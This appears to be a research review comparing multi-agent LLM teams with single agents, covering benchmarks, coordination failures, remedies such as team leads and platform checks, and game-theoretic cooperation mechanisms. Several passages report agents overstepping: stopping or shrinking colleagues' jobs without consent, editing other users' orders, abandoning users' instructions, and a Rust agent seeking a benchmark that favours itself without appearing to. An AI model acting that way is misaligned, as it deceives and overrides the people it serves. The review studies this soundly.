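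The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in those cases, while using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did. It also did not reduce wrongful changes to the database, although that was the main reason to expect a team to help.

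But the team had a serious design flaw. The orchestrator never saw descriptions of the tools it was giving orders about, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its data-changing orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the main experiment with it. They also tested only one kind of team, whereas the rule had predicted which of four kinds would work best. The results are therefore good evidence against using this team in customer service, but weaker evidence against the rule.

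Their statistical objection applies more widely. A team's gain is its score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent gets lucky, its score goes up and the apparent gain goes down by the same amount. So low single-agent scores will tend to go with gains, and high ones with losses, even if teams make no difference. Each score is based on 20 tasks, so this effect could account for some of the rule's success on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

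To avoid the problem, Yang and Shi measured each model's capability on the companies other than the one they were analysing. They still could not tell whether teams help strong models less, because the estimated slope of −0.41 had a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero (−1.51 to 0.68).

### A single agent with the same resources

A team also makes more model calls than one agent, so it may do better just because it gets more attempts. A single agent can instead answer the question several times and take the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared when the agent could make several attempts.

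One of these studies, by Choi and colleagues, compared debate with voting on 14 model-benchmark pairs. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time, and a majority vote among five agents was right 74.7 percent of the time. Debate then lowered the five agents' accuracy to 71.5 percent, which was still better than a single attempt.

The vote was also much cheaper. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers would use as many tokens as a debate among K agents over T rounds:

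equivalent number of answers = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

The first term counts the agents' own calls. The second counts the messages they read, and r is the share of tokens in one call that the model writes. For five agents and two rounds, with r at one half, the total is 10 + 10 = 20. A fair comparison for that debate would be a vote among 20 answers, although in this case a vote among five was enough to beat the debate.

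Voting works well when answers can match exactly, as with numbers or multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't work for a long report or a program. For those, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests comparing the team with several independent drafts and one further model call to read them all.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that discussion helps agents with identical information. As with the missing-information theorem, their messages can't add anything about the answer that wasn't already in the shared material, so agents can gain information from one another only if they start with different evidence. Discussion can still help by giving the model more time to work, but a single agent can use that time too.

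Agents may still fail to use the information they hold as a group. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, and the group's private facts combined pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running the other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

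Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of when discussion does harm. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*, however many of the others are right. If a share *p* of the agents is right to begin with, then

expected change in one round = (1 − p)a − pb

This is negative when *p* is above *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, discussion lowers the accuracy of any group that starts above 67 percent. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2, the threshold is 33 percent. So a threshold like the one Kim and colleagues found is not surprising, but there is no obvious reason for it to be 45 percent everywhere. It should depend on how easily the agents talk one another into and out of mistakes, which will vary with the model and the task.

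*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) takes the case for a single agent further. In many teams, every agent runs on the same model and differs only in its instructions, tools and place in the workflow. One agent can play all these roles in turn within a single conversation, first as the planner, then as the programmer and so on. This can also be cheaper, because the system can reuse its processing of the text so far (the KV cache) instead of starting again for each role. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a single agent with the same tools and retrieved material often did as well as a team or better, at much lower cost.

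This is a strong argument for using one agent by default when it can have all the information and there is no hurry. It doesn't apply when permissions are meant to keep the roles apart, as in TeamBench, and a single agent that plays the roles in turn loses the speed of parallel work. The argument also doesn't settle whether agents that serve different users should have a team lead.

### Swarms of up to 80 agents

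Larger groups are harder to organise because communication grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues estimate, based on teams of up to four, that ten agents would need about 157 turns for a task that takes a single agent seven turns. When they tested teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

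Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. Some swarms were told only to form teams and work together. Others were given a list of teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third version, one agent was chief executive and the rest had to take assignments from it.

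The choice of organisation made little difference. All three versions produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that people couldn't follow. This is weak evidence that hierarchy is useless, because it's hard to tell which organisation is better when all the games are bad, and because the hierarchy existed only in the agents' instructions.

The choice of model mattered much more. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposals to add code to the shared version) but merged few of them. Many of the proposals conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. A high merge rate is therefore not enough to show that agents are collaborating. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both merged most of its work and shared a fair amount of code between agents.

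Agents can safely avoid each other when the work divides easily. In another experiment, Anthropic told 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They could use a forum, they reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating. With Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

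That is about three times as many flaws per token, but the independent agents had to search the core code, and roughly half of the swarm's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods were about equally efficient, so much of the apparent gain may have come from the swarm's freedom to search elsewhere. The swarm still contributed something different, because its agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. One agent missing a flaw does not spoil another's work, whereas one badly designed part of a game can break several others.

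### Predicting failures from the design

Ideally, a developer would know how a team of agents is likely to fail before building it. Developers can use MAST to name a failure afterwards, but it doesn't link failures to particular designs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tries to make that link. It describes a design by who can message whom, who decides, when the agents act, how the system combines their answers, when it stops and what it does if something fails. It then predicts the kind of error each of five designs will make.

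The test used 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, could not search the web, and forecast events that had been resolved after the model's training data ended. Each forecast received a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and the average splits into three parts:

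Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is high if, for example, a team gives each of a set of events an 80 percent chance and only half of them happen. Resolution is high if the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't.

The split can reveal differences between teams with the same total score. Suppose half of the events happen. A team that always compromises on 50 percent scores 0.25, with no calibration error and no resolution. It needs to stop averaging away its information. A team that always says 0 or 100 percent, and is right three times out of four, also scores 0.25. It gains 0.0625 from better resolution but loses the same amount through overconfidence, so it needs to be less certain.

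Three of the five predictions came true, but if each had an even chance, three or more would come true half the time. The differences between pairs of designs were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The paper is presented as a first test of the method, and its claims don't extend to other models or subjects. A larger study might show that some designs reliably produce certain errors, but developers can't yet predict a team's weaknesses from its design.

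### Searching for a workflow automatically

Software can also search for a good design by proposing a workflow, running it on sample tasks, keeping it if the score improves, and trying variations. Some methods choose a different workflow for each query. Kim and colleagues cite one such method, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), that performed about as well as other systems at 6 to 45 percent of their cost.

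The comparison with a single agent is much less favourable. Yang and Shi report that Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) tested automatically generated teams against one agent that answered five times and took a vote. The teams mostly did worse, at up to ten times the cost, except on a set of very hard maths questions. Here too, the size of the gap depended on the baseline. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the teams were on average 0.7 points behind a single attempt but 4.1 points behind the vote.

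A search that never tries repeated attempts by one agent can therefore select an expensive team that would lose to a simple vote among those attempts. Adding that option to the candidates is easy, but ensuring that the winner stays the best when the task or the model changes is harder. The search picks whatever scored highest on its sample tasks, so part of the winner's lead is likely to be luck, and another part may depend on how one model behaves. The formula that chose hybrid teams for three newer models went wrong similarly because it relied on a pattern from older models.

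## Instructions, team leads and platform checks

A developer can also change what the agents read or what the platform lets them do, without changing the models or the organisation. This may take only a few sentences in a prompt, one extra agent or a small software check, so a remedy that worked everywhere would take very little effort. Two studies from 2026 come close to testing whether such remedies work everywhere. *The Collaboration Tax* measures one kind of failure in models from seven providers and tries a single set of instructions against it. Paliskara and colleagues try remedies in four environments where each agent serves a different person.

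### What two agents lose by sharing a puzzle

In *The Collaboration Tax*, a model first gets a whole puzzle and solves it alone. Then two copies of the model get the same puzzle with the information divided between them. In a maze, for example, each copy sees about half of the squares, and they have to exchange messages to find a route. A program scores each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The collaboration tax is the loss:

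tax = average score of one agent with the whole puzzle − average score of two agents with part each

Each average covers 50 runs. The single agent gets one chance to check and revise its answer, because a partner's messages give a pair similar chances. These are the averages for 11 models on 32 puzzles:

| Puzzles | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Share lost by pairs |
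|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational, such as questions about a family tree | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint, such as scheduling | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

(The last column averages many separate ratios, so it differs slightly from what the other columns give.)

The single agent with both partial views had to merge them itself, and it did almost as well as when it saw the whole puzzle. So 80 to 86 percent of the performance loss comes from using two agents, and the rest comes from the difficulty of merging the views.

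All 11 models lost the most on the spatial puzzles and the least on the constraint puzzles. The weakest models lost about half of their score overall, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. The paper concludes that the tax falls steadily as models become more capable, based on a chart that ranks the models by their average tax. Any set of models ranked this way would show a steady fall.

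The paper also reports results for a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, in pairs with three stronger models. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352, and two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.869. A pair with one of each scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61, so the stronger model made up for much of the weaker one's shortfall.

An earlier study, *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), found the same kind of loss when it tested 32 models on divided mazes. It proposed "relay inference", in which a stronger model does the first steps of a task and a weaker one continues, and reported large gains for weak models. Merely letting the stronger model speak first seems to be a poor substitute. In *The Collaboration Tax*, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.756 when the weaker model opened the conversation and 0.706 when GPT-5 did. The order made almost no difference with the other two partners.

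### Four rules for a conversation

*The Collaboration Tax* collected 700 descriptions of failed runs and sorted them into four kinds of failure.

Some agents report details that neither agent can see. Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents were sharing a street map when one of them swapped rows and columns while listing its walls. The other corrected some coordinates but accepted the list, so they planned a route around walls that did not exist. Other agents never ask for the information they need. Two GPT-4o mini agents solving a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues but never asked each other for any, and they got 1 of 12 answers right.

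In the third kind of failure, the agents never combine their views. Two DeepSeek agents ended their conversation after four messages, having agreed on only the first step through a maze. In the fourth, no one checks the answer. Another DeepSeek agent drew a combined map with a wall on one square, proposed a route through that square, and declared the task finished in the same message.

Two thirds of failed conversations had at least two of these faults, and 13 percent had none. The researchers wrote a rule against each fault and added all four to the agents' prompt. They also tried leaving out one rule at a time. The numbers below are the percentage of the tax that the pairs recovered:

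| Rules in the prompt | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 27 | 41 | 53 |
| Without "give the source of every value, or mark it as assumed" | 37 | −2 | 46 |
| Without "use your second message to ask for a specific fact" | 12 | 18 | 28 |
| Without "list the facts from both views before proposing an answer" | 30 | 28 | 55 |
| Without "let nobody finish until the other agent has redone the working" | 2 | 3 | 29 |

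With all four rules, pairs recovered 38 percent of the tax on average, which is a lot for a few sentences. They still scored below a single agent in every family of puzzles. The estimates are also rough. The one for relational puzzles, for example, is 41 percent, plus or minus 38 percentage points.

I think the table supports a simpler reading than the paper's: the recheck rule matters for every family of puzzles. In every column, dropping it does the most harm or comes within about five points of doing so. Averaged over all the puzzles, pairs without it recovered only 10 percent of the tax. The paper instead interprets the results as showing a different bottleneck for each family, with rechecking mattering most for spatial puzzles, sources for relational ones, and questions for constraint puzzles. If any of these rules transfers widely, it is probably the recheck rule.

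It is less clear whether the rules help all models, because the paper breaks the recovery down by puzzle family, not by model. The pairs in one before-and-after comparison averaged 0.40 without the rules, while like pairs of all 11 models averaged about 0.62, so weaker models were probably overrepresented in that comparison. The paper also gives the average gain as 0.079 in one place and 0.037 in another. With the rules, conversations took fewer turns but contained 43 percent more text. Every test used two agents and an artificial puzzle, so the results provide little evidence about larger teams or ordinary work.

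In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy on the divided mazes. They asked whether agents that can send only very short messages should send an answer or a probability.

Suppose agent A's evidence makes "yes" 70 percent likely, and agent B's evidence would move that to either 85 or 55 percent. If B can send only an answer, it replies "yes" in both cases, and A learns nothing about B's evidence. If B can reply "55 percent", A can combine this with another fact whose meaning depends on B's evidence, and may find that "yes" is only 45 percent likely and the answer should be "no". In this example, agents that exchange only answers choose differently from a fully informed agent a quarter of the time.

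This only works if the agents are well calibrated, and language models often are not. In tests by Shi and colleagues, pairs of models that stated probabilities often did no better than pairs that sent only their preferred move. Correcting the probabilities before using them helped consistently across the models tested. A program learns the correction from conversations with known answers, so the method may be general even if each correction suits only one model or task.

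### Separate agents for separate people

The two agents in these puzzles always want the same thing. Paliskara and colleagues study agents whose users want different things from one limited resource, though their requests leave room for sensible compromises. They built 77 scenarios in four environments, 74 of which form a benchmark called MAMUBench:

- In the token-budget environment, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent running jobs overnight, and all the jobs draw on a budget that is too small for them.
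- In the merge queue, four agents each have to fix a code change and get it into a release, but there are too few test machines for all four. (These three scenarios are not in MAMUBench.)
- In the clinic, 17 to 52 agents book urgent patients into a full calendar. To make room, an agent has to move a routine appointment and rebook the patient who loses it.
- In the group orders, 4 to 16 personal assistants share a food order or a travel booking, and one user has made a specific request, such as having only a side dish.

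In each environment, they tested a coordinator, a peer-to-peer team, and a "silent team", which is the same team without a way to send messages. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second, as percentages:

| Environment and measure | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team | Remedy | Team with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 | A team lead that ranks jobs by value | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
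| Merge queue: value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 | A lead, a priority order and a rule to drop the last change | 97 / 97 |
| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3 / 74.2 | 70.5 / 65.3 | Stricter booking instructions | 95.3 / 91.8 |
| Group orders: runs that honour the request | 88 / 75 | 44 / 37 | No checkout while messages are unread | Recovers 73.1 / 62.3 of failed runs, against 45.5 / 30.3 for a plain rerun |

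Teams did worse than a coordinator in every setting, and a different remedy helped in each. Knowing what each remedy changed helps in judging whether it would work elsewhere.

### Someone has to set priorities

In one token-budget scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's jobs are evidence for a launch decision on Monday, while Rosa says hers can easily wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, the tokens run out when most of the jobs are about a third complete, and an unfinished job is worth nothing. Silent teams did little better than if nobody had intervened, reaching 7 percent of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

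Being able to talk helped, but many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. Agents running the GPT models and Qwen3.8-max also overstepped, stopping or shrinking other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because at least some agents were reducing demand, but few users would want an agent to treat their colleagues' work this way.

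The remedy was a team lead with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it could only advise. Both beat the leaderless team at every size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. Since advice was enough, the agents mainly needed someone to decide which jobs mattered most, not a lead with special powers. Two further instructions, one about releasing reserves and one telling the other agents to defer to the lead, changed the average by less than a point.

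The comparison with the coordinator is uneven, however. The lead was told to spend tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, whereas the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. Part of the lead's advantage may come from this clearer goal. The Sonnet 5 results are also less certain than they look, because technical errors removed many runs, including 121 of 200 in one four-user condition.

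The merge queue shows how much the lead's instructions matter. In the hardest scenario, there is one test machine, the release closes after 105 minutes, and the four changes need 130 minutes of testing. These are the scores as percentages of the best possible result:

| Added to the team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65 | 55 |
| A lead without guidance | 38 | 44 |
| A written charter: agree early on an order, by value per minute of testing | 81 | 58 |
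| The charter, with a definition of value | 100 | 59 |
| The release manager's priority order | 97 | 67 |
| The order, and a rule that the last change drops out | 83 | 95 |
| The order and a lead | 45 | 67 |
| The order and a lead whose first message drops the last change | 95 | 96 |
| (A coordinator instead of a team) | 79 | 79 |

A lead without guidance made both models' teams worse. Even when everyone knew the priority order, Opus 5 teams scored 45 percent with a lead and 97 percent without one. The same charter with a definition of value raised Opus 5 from 65 to 100 percent but Sonnet 5 only from 55 to 59. Small differences in this table mean little, because the conditions with a priority order or a definition of value had only four or five runs each, but a gap as large as 97 against 45 is unlikely to be due to chance.

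The last team remedy did well with both models, but it nearly gave them the solution. The best plan in this scenario is to merge the first three changes in priority order and drop the fourth, and the remedy included an instruction for the lead to drop the fourth. Using this remedy requires a person who already knows the priorities.

Other evidence suggests that naming a leader does little by itself. Anthropic's game-building swarms gained almost nothing from having a chief executive named in the prompt. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) told one agent in a coding team, in a single sentence, that it was the coordinator. Across six conditions in which the agents' work conflicted, only one difference between teams with and without a coordinator remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In that condition, teams without a coordinator succeeded in 20 of 20 runs,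 and teams with one succeeded in 6 of 10.

Talking more didn't always help in that study either. In teams of two or four, one agent handled two connected steps and made them fit. In teams of eight, different agents handled those steps and no agent was responsible for making them fit. All ten eight-agent teams discussed the detail that mattered, how to round numbers, and sent more messages than the four-agent teams, but they all failed in the same way.

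*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) draws on research about human teams for the principle that a leader helps only by supplying something the team would otherwise lack. This fits these results, because the token-budget teams lacked priorities. A lead told to set priorities supplied some, but a lead with no guidance had nothing comparable to offer.

### Follow-through in the clinic

In one clinic scenario, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, calls to move next week's routine blood test. An hour later his daughter calls about her inhaler and mentions to a different agent that her father has just started an antibiotic. The antibiotic interacts with warfarin, so he needs the test today. Half of the scenarios spread the facts over several calls like this, and in the other half the patient explains everything in one call.

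Scattering the facts cut the success rate of GPT-5.6-sol's team from 92.8 to 56.9 percent, while its coordinator's fell only from 96.8 to 92.6. Opus 5's team succeeded about 70 percent of the time either way. The problem in most of the cases it missed was instead that its agents booked the urgent patient for a later day and left today's routine appointments in place. When the facts were scattered and Opus 5's team missed a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for Sonnet 5.

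In the clinic, silent teams did as well as teams that could send messages, or better, for four of the five models. On runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5's silent team succeeded 81.0 percent of the time and its talking team 69.5 percent. Only GPT-5.6-terra's team did better with messages, succeeding 66.6 percent of the time with them and 63.4 percent without.

Silent clinic teams still had a shared calendar and shared patient notes, which the token-budget teams lacked. An agent that learned something about a patient could write it where the next agent would look, which explains why silence did no harm. Messages sometimes did harm, possibly because sending one ended an agent's turn, so an agent that wrote to a colleague before booking a slot gave others the chance to act first.

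Shared notes only help if agents write them, and whether they do depends on the model. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave various models the same shared store without telling them to coordinate through it. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 50 of 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 0 of 100. The difference came mainly from whether the agents wrote anything to the store. A common platform therefore doesn't guarantee that a new model will use it.

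The best instructions for the clinic required agents to look for a routine appointment to move before putting an urgent patient on a waiting list or a later date, to act on what one caller says about another patient, and to book the urgent patient before doing anything else. With these, both teams overtook their coordinators, although the coordinators never received the new instructions and might have improved too.

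The effects match the earlier diagnosis. Opus 5 scored 94 to 95 percent with each of three sets of instructions, all of which contained the first part. It usually had the facts already and needed prompting to use them. Sonnet 5 reached 91.8 percent with the instruction to act on what callers say, but only 82.9 percent when another instruction replaced it.

The wording is closely tailored to this clinic, down to the detail that relatives' records are filed under the caller's family name. Advice that helps here could do harm elsewhere. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies by comparing reports, but as they became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Telling such an agent to act on whatever it hears would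 probably make it easier to fool. Anthropic says more generally that an agent that becomes more receptive to a lone informed colleague also becomes more receptive to a liar.

### Reading before ordering

In one of the group orders, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget. Darius has coeliac disease, but according to his notes, two cheap side dishes are enough for him and the team's money should not go on the expensive gluten-free dishes. An order that respects this costs $91.90, so the agents can easily exceed the budget by adding something they think he would prefer.

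In 94 to 99 percent of completed team orders, the agents had passed such requests on to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent of them. A message arrives only after the recipient finishes its current turn, so an agent could place the order while the message was waiting. Teams honoured the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when the ordering agent had it in context, and 19 to 36 percent of the time when it didn't.

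This explains why a lead did not help. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and let only the lead's agent check out, but that agent could still do so too early. With Opus 5, the restriction kept the request in 47.4 percent of reruns, compared with 45.5 percent for a plain rerun of the same orders. With Sonnet 5, it did slightly worse than a plain rerun, at 29.4 percent compared with 30.3 percent.

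The successful remedy was a platform check that refused the order until the agent had read all its messages. Like the counter that refuses the twenty-first command run, it works whether or not the agent remembers the rule. But the check cannot make the agent respect what it reads, and more than a quarter of the failed Opus 5 orders failed again. Adding notes to the order and making each agent approve its own user's items raised the recovery rates to 78.9 and 72.0 percent, but the margins of error overlap with those for the simple check.

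Most of the check's benefit for Opus 5 seems to come from the request arriving in time. After Paliskara and colleagues adjust for that, at most 10 points of the gain remain for Opus 5 and at most 17 for Sonnet 5. The adjustment describes an association, so it can't prove what caused the gain.

Instructions only partly solved the problem here, unlike in the clinic. In a separate test with new runs, the agents had house rules against checking out before everyone had ordered and against changing another person's items without permission. The share of orders that honoured the request rose from 44 to 58 percent with Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 percent with Sonnet 5, still well below the share with the coordinator. More than 90 percent of harmful edits to other users' items still happened before the editing agent had received any message from that user's agent.

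### Would these remedies work elsewhere?

The team lead is the only remedy that Paliskara and colleagues tried in three of the environments. It helped with the token budget, did harm in the hardest merge queue unless it came with the right guidance, and made no real difference to group orders. The leads had different powers and instructions, so this was not a clean test of one mechanism. Still, the mixed results are a good reason not to expect a lead to fix an unfamiliar team.

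We know less about the other remedies, because Paliskara and colleagues designed them after seeing what went wrong and then tested them in the same environments. Nobody has tried the clinic's booking rules in a different kind of appointment system, for example. All the remedy tests used only the two Claude models, although the GPT models and Qwen had failed in different ways. A rule that makes Opus 5 bolder about moving routine appointments might be a bad one for a model that already stops other people's jobs without asking.

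The size of the original gaps may not carry over either. Paliskara and colleagues chose clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle about 80 percent of the time. That choice makes it easier to attribute a team's failures to coordination, but it also favours the coordinator. More testing would be expensive, since running MAMUBench's 74 scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

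The way they found the remedies may transfer better than the remedies themselves. They checked whether the agents acted at all, whether the right agent had the facts, and whether it had them in time, and each answer pointed to a different repair. Others could use the same checks to choose a remedy, but so far the people doing this have had full records of every run and a score for the result.

Every remedy in the table depends on a person who writes the agents' instructions, appoints a team lead or controls the platform. Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents meeting by chance may have no such person in common.

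Agents sometimes settle a conflict themselves. In several runs of Anthropic's experiment with three rival programming languages, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a speed contest, and the losers handed the program over to the winner. The agent working in Rust had expected to win, and it looked for a way to measure speed that would favour Rust without appearing to. The contest ended the conflict, but it required the losing agents to abandon their users' instructions.

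## Incentives for agents with different goals

When agents work for different people, an agent that cooperates may serve its own user less well. Incentives can make cooperating the best way for each agent to get what its user wants. Economists have studied this problem for decades and have proved theorems about what incentives can and cannot achieve.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde et al.) compares four mechanisms of this kind: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. None of them forbids any action or adds points from outside. The examples below use a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

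### Repetition and reputation

If the same two players keep meeting, each can base its next move on what the other did before. One strategy is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. Suppose both players follow it, and after each round there is another one with probability δ. A player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 3 once, and then 1 in every later round because the other player never cooperates again:

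3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/2

A player who defects gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. When δ is 1/2, there is one later round on average, so the expected gain and loss cancel out.

The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If δ is 0.8, the defector loses an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 ≈ 1.95 points over three rounds of punishment, more than the 1 point gained by defecting. But this works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they know, both will defect in that round because no one can punish them afterward. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

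Reputation can sustain cooperation among agents that meet a new partner every round, as long as they can see the partner's record. Every agent starts in good standing and loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing. From then on, everyone defects against that agent. They keep their own good standing when they do, because the defection is a fair punishment. If all agents follow this rule, a defector again loses 1 point in every later round, so the threshold is still 1/2.

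The rule requires a lot of information. If agent B defected against agent C, a new partner has to know whether C deserved it, which depends on whom C had defected against, and so on. The rule also requires agents to have a lasting identity. Anthropic points out that agents currently have no reputation to lose and that people can copy or repurpose them. An owner could presumably escape a bad record by starting a fresh copy under a new name.

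### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. It announces its plan in advance. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Player 1 then gets these payoffs:

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 delegates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
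|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other player delegates too. This only holds if the mediator doesn't cooperate for a player who delegates alone. Otherwise, the other player could defect and get 3 points.

A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the players. Suppose both sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points:

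| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Player 1 defects | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

Under the contract, cooperating gives a player 2 points and defecting gives 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperating the better choice. The contract applies only if both players sign, and a player who expects both to defect without it has a good reason to sign.

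Both mechanisms need somebody outside the game to carry out the mediator's plan or collect the payments. Contracts also require something that both sides value and can transfer. Tewolde and colleagues note that letting one player commit first, or having a neutral party recommend moves, would help no more than a promise, because defecting would still yield a higher payoff.

### What the theorem promises

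Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. If some combination of actions would give every player a higher payoff than an equilibrium of the original game does, a mediator or a contract can support those higher payoffs in a new equilibrium. Repetition and reputation can too, if another round is likely enough.

The new equilibrium is "subgame perfect", which means that the players would want to carry out their threats if the need arose. For reputation, the proof of subgame perfection requires the full record, including what partners' earlier partners did. With less information, the theorem guarantees only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may depend on empty threats.

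However, the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. In a repeated game, cooperating only loses points if the other player always defects. If the other player will neither delegate nor sign, a player gains nothing by delegating or signing.

An agent that cooperates first in a repeated game loses a point if its partner defects, whereas an agent that delegates to a well-designed mediator or signs a contract can still get the 1 point from mutual defection if its partner refuses. This difference, which the theorem ignores, is a reason to expect mediators and contracts to work better than repetition in practice.

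### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. None of these is a current top model. They told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models three times. In the repeated games, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted on the proposals, and the winning design became available.

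There were three games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each choose between keeping a point and putting it in a pot that grows by half and is then shared equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both sellers get the lower price, but the seller who named it gains 2 points and the other loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

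On the scale below, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs in the paper:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
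| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. All the mechanisms raised the average, but their ranking isn't fixed. The margins of error for repetition and mediators overlap, and repetition did best in the trust game.

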